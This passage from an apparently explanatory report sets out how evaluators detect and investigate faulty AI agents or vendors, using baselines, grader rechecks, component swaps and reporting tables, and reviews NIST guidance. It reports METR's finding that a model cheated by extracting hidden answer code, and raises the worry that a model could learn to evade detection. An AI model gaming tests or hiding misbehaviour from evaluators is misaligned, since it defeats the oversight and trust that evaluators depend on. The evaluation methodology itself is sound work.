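Hospital investigators work in much the same order. Under HQIP's guidance for national clinical audits, the audit's staff first recheck their own data and analysis. They then ask the hospital's lead clinician about data errors or other explanations, and they formally notify the chief executive only if the result still stands. British health researchers also use a longer sequence called the pyramid of investigation, which starts with the data, then covers patient mix, resources and processes of care, and ends with the individual clinician. Pavlou and colleagues name poor data and imperfect risk adjustment as reasons why hospitals vary more than chance predicts, which supports checking data and patient mix first.

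### Ruling out the grader and the tasks

Suppose six of the flagged agent's 200 runs never reached the grader and went into the record as failures. That is too few to explain 30 extra failures. The grader itself could still be at fault, but to cause the whole excess it would have to fail 15% of the agent's runs wrongly. The chance that a person who regrades 30 random runs would see no such mistake is

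0.85³⁰ = 0.8%

Thirty clean runs show that the grader isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be part of the problem. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of runs would produce thirty clean runs 21% of the time.

Grading errors can also look like faults in an agent's behavior. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes agents that solved a customer-service task and reported high confidence, but looked overconfident because a wrong answer key marked them as failing. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

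The next thing to check is task mix. Suppose the agent drew slightly harder tasks, on which a healthy agent would fail 123 times instead of 120. Pavlou and colleagues define a risk-adjusted rate as the overall rate multiplied by the ratio of observed to expected failures. Using the baseline as the overall rate gives 60% × 150/123, or 73.2%. The harder tasks account for about 2 of the 15 points, and the adjusted rate is still above the agent's upper 99.8% limit of 70.7%.

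### Why the first estimate is usually too extreme

The tester noticed this agent because its failure rate was high, and bad luck may have contributed to that rate. The table shows how much luck exaggerates the failure rate of an agent that crosses the limit in 200 runs.

| True failure rate | Chance of crossing the upper 99.8% limit | Average observed rate when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 71.7% |
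| 65% | 4% | 72.1% |
| 70% | 41% | 73.1% |
| 75% | 92% | 75.5% |

An agent that really fails 65% of the time can only be flagged when it does much worse than usual, so when it is flagged, its excess over the baseline looks more than twice as large as it is. Agents with large faults can cross the limit without much bad luck, so their excess is exaggerated less. On the next set of runs, the flagged agents will on average be closer to the baseline, an effect called regression towards the mean. A vendor's results will therefore often improve after a warning even if the vendor has changed nothing.

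The remedy, as in the two-wave test described earlier, is to estimate the agent's failure rate from new runs alone. It matters whether the tester uses the old tasks or new ones. If a healthy agent failed 75% of its first runs by bad luck, its expected failure rate on a second attempt at the same tasks is

p + ρ × (75% − p)

where p is the baseline and ρ is the intraclass correlation described earlier. With ρ at 0.6, that is 69%, because much of the bad luck was in the draw of tasks and the tasks are still hard. On new tasks, the expected rate is 60%. A rerun of the old tasks is therefore a poor way to clear an agent unless a healthy agent attempts them too.

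Repeating the old tasks is still useful for finding the cause. Researchers at Princeton University distinguish agents that always fail the same tasks from agents whose failures vary between attempts. A missing tool would produce the first pattern, while occasional misrouting to bad servers would produce something closer to the second.

### Swapping one part at a time

Suppose the flagged agent and a healthy one attempt the same 200 new tasks. The flagged agent fails 146 and the healthy one fails 121. Only the flagged agent fails on 40 tasks, and only the healthy one fails on 15. The difference of 25 tasks has a standard error of about √(40 + 15), or 7.4, so it is 3.4 standard errors from zero. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give only 2.7. Miller provides formulas for paired comparisons of two models.

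The flagged agent is therefore worse, and the extra failures don't come from the tasks. To find the component responsible, the tester swaps one component at a time between the two agents and keeps the tasks fixed. The last two columns show what the tester might see if the flagged agent's tools time out after 5 seconds instead of 60, and what the tester might see if its model is weak.

| Version tested on the same 200 tasks | Failures, wrong timeout | Failures, weak model |
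|---|---|---|
| Flagged agent, unchanged | 146 | 146 |
| Healthy agent, unchanged | 121 | 121 |
| Flagged agent on the healthy agent's servers | 144 | 147 |
| Flagged agent with the healthy agent's timeout | 122 | 143 |
| Flagged agent with the healthy agent's model | 145 | 119 |
| Healthy agent with the flagged agent's timeout | 147 | 124 |
| Healthy agent with the flagged agent's model | 120 | 148 |

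The last two rows are worth the extra runs because a change that repairs the flagged agent might help any agent. For instance, a longer timeout might reduce failures slightly in all of them. If moving the suspect part to a healthy agent causes the same failures there, the evidence that this part is responsible is much stronger. The tester should interleave runs of the different versions so that a temporary server slowdown doesn't affect only one of them.

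Swapping one part at a time can mislead when a fault needs two parts, such as a prompt template that fails only with one host's software, because replacing either part seems to fix the problem. If the agent has two separate faults, each swap brings only a partial recovery. A tester who tries 20 settings will probably find one that seems to help by chance, so the apparent fix needs a separate test on new tasks. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives similar advice about improving prompts. It calls reusing the tuning data for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also recommends labelling each log with the purpose of the run, which would keep these experiments out of the next monthly total.

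If a timeout setting caused the anomaly, the finding is a configuration fault. If the operator set that timeout, the vendor has done nothing wrong, and the operator should mark the earlier results as affected or rerun them. If the agent has a real weakness, the operator may want to send its jobs elsewhere, but a weak model isn't evidence of misconduct. To claim that the vendor secretly substituted a cheaper model, the tester would need to compare the agent's model with a reference copy of the one the vendor promised.

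### A minimum report

The report should let a reader repeat the main calculation and see how the tester handled awkward runs. A full table would have a column for every agent, but this one combines the other 19 into a single column.

| | Flagged agent | Other 19 agents | All 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Graded fraction | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Failures | 150 | 2,280 | 2,430 |
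| Failures expected from the tasks | 123 | 2,277 | 2,400 |
| Adjusted failure rate (95% interval) | 73.2% (67.3% to 79.0%) | 60.1% (58.5% to 61.6%) | 60.8% (59.2% to 62.3%) |
| 99.8% limits for each agent | 49.3% to 70.7% | 49.3% to 70.7% | Not applied |
| Agents outside the limits | 1 of 1 | 0 of 19 | 1 of 20 |
| Failures: wrong answer | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Failures: tool error | 48 | 399 | 447 |
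| Failures: refusal | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Failures: deleted record | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Failures: interrupted and never graded | 6 | 57 | 63 |
| Runs excluded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate if interrupted runs are excluded | 74.2% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Failures in the retest on 200 new tasks | 146 | 121 (one agent) | Not applied |

The report should include the pooled failure rate of 60.8%, because most readers will have seen it before and it shows how little the fault changed the overall result. The number of agents compared is just as important, because one agent outside the 99.8% limits is surprising among 20 but not among 2,000.

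The flagged agent has 48 tool errors, while the others average 21. That suggests checking its tools first, but a weak model also makes bad tool calls, so the error count doesn't establish the cause. The report should therefore add the results of the swaps, the software and grader versions, the dates, and where the 60% baseline came from. It should also state whether the tester widened the limits for overdispersion and whether they chose the limits before seeing the results.

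### How three rules gave three answers

The rows on excluded and interrupted runs matter. How those runs are handled changes the flagged agent's failure rate by less than a percentage point in the table, but in a real evaluation it changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

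| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because few of the tasks are long. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the remaining runs provide little evidence of how the model handles them.

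Each rule also rests on a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, although it might have if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as success assumes the model could have solved the task honestly. Excluding runs with cheating assumes the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, which is doubtful if it cheats when stuck. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it was right to publish all of them.

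The same choice can determine whether a source is flagged. Suppose a healthy-looking agent succeeds in 80 of its 200 runs but cheats in 25 of those 80. Its failure rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 68.6% if the tester drops the 25 runs, and 72.5% if cheating counts as failure. Only the last is outside the 99.8% limits. The tester should therefore choose the rule in advance, apply it to every source, and show the results under the alternatives.

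METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Before attributing cheating to the model's conduct, the last item in the order of investigation, a tester should therefore check whether the model still cheats under another agent's prompts.

### What existing guidance asks for

The most relevant official guidance in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests. It covers both language models and agents, with sections on setting objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark tested.

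Princeton University's comment quotes a recommendation to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. This is particularly useful for finding faulty sources, because readers can calculate per-source rates themselves if each item is also labeled with its source. NIST's draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat it as a prerequisite for judging safety. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service benchmark across all models, which the accuracy scores didn't show.

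The researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on what models can do and pays too little attention to reliability. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts per task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They want reports to include variation between attempts, worst-case results and the severity of failures. The severity figures would clearly help with faults that are easily mistaken for ordinary failures. Consistency scores are less helpful, because an agent with a wrong setting can fail the same tasks every time and look very consistent. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary, and they are recommending their own framework.

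The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and comes closer to describing the early steps of an investigation. It tells evaluators to record the provider and settings, keep full logs, read the transcripts of failed or odd runs, and decide whether a problem requires rerunning part of the test. It warns that a provider may serve a degraded model and suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores. But its guidance excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't specify how far a source's results must differ from those of the others before evaluators should act.

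In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations ask NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. They also want results broken down by legally protected group in areas such as housing and lending. An operator may need this breakdown as well as one by vendor, since a vendor could have a normal overall rate and still fail one group of customers. In NFHA's own tests of housing recommendations, people who read the raw data found prompt-template failures that the automated scoring had missed.

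### Whether to name the vendor

Publishing a vendor's name helps customers avoid a bad service and gives the vendor a reason to fix it. Moonshot publishes named results for the companies that serve its models, and HAL put public notes on its own leaderboard after Liu's audit. But Pavlou and colleagues point out that labelling a hospital an outlier may bring intense scrutiny and drive patients away, while failing to label a bad one may put patients in danger.

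A tester who names vendors after a single test can end up naming mostly innocent ones. Suppose that one vendor in 100 has a fault that raises its failure rate from 60% to 75%, and that the tester has 200 runs from each. If the tester names every vendor above the upper 95% limit, only about 28% of those named will be faulty. If a vendor must cross the limit again in 200 new runs, the figure rises to about 94%. Retesting before publication is therefore far more useful than careful wording afterwards. However, retesting only protects against chance. A grader that misreads one vendor's format will produce the same false result twice, so the vendor should also see its data and have a chance to explain them before publication.

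Small vendors are harder to judge, because the results of 20 runs can fit both a healthy service and a very bad one. Pavlou and colleagues mention excluding units that are too small for one of their models. It is still better to list such a vendor in the report, with its number of runs, its interval and a note that the data are too few to judge, because readers might take its absence for a clean result.

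Confidentiality can limit what a tester may publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developers who have to fix the problem. For a flagged vendor, the public could get the table, while the vendor gets the logs after the operator has removed customers' details. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the company they test.

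METR's report shows why that disclosure matters. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A tester should settle publication rights before the evaluation begins, ideally with a contract that lets them publish each source's number of runs, failure rate and limits whatever the result.

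Vendors can also learn what to optimise from a published method. NFHA warns in its letter that evaluation frameworks often become targets, and ISED warns that developers can train on published test questions or on synthetic ones derived from them. The usual compromise is to publish the rules and limits but keep many of the tasks secret. ISED suggests using the secret tasks as a control. If a vendor fails 55% of 200 public tasks and 70% of 200 secret ones, the gap is 3.1 standard errors. If other vendors show a similar gap, the secret tasks may be harder.

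Adaptation is harder to detect in behaviour than in scores. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A flagged source that suddenly looks clean therefore deserves another test, with tasks and checks its vendor hasn't seen.
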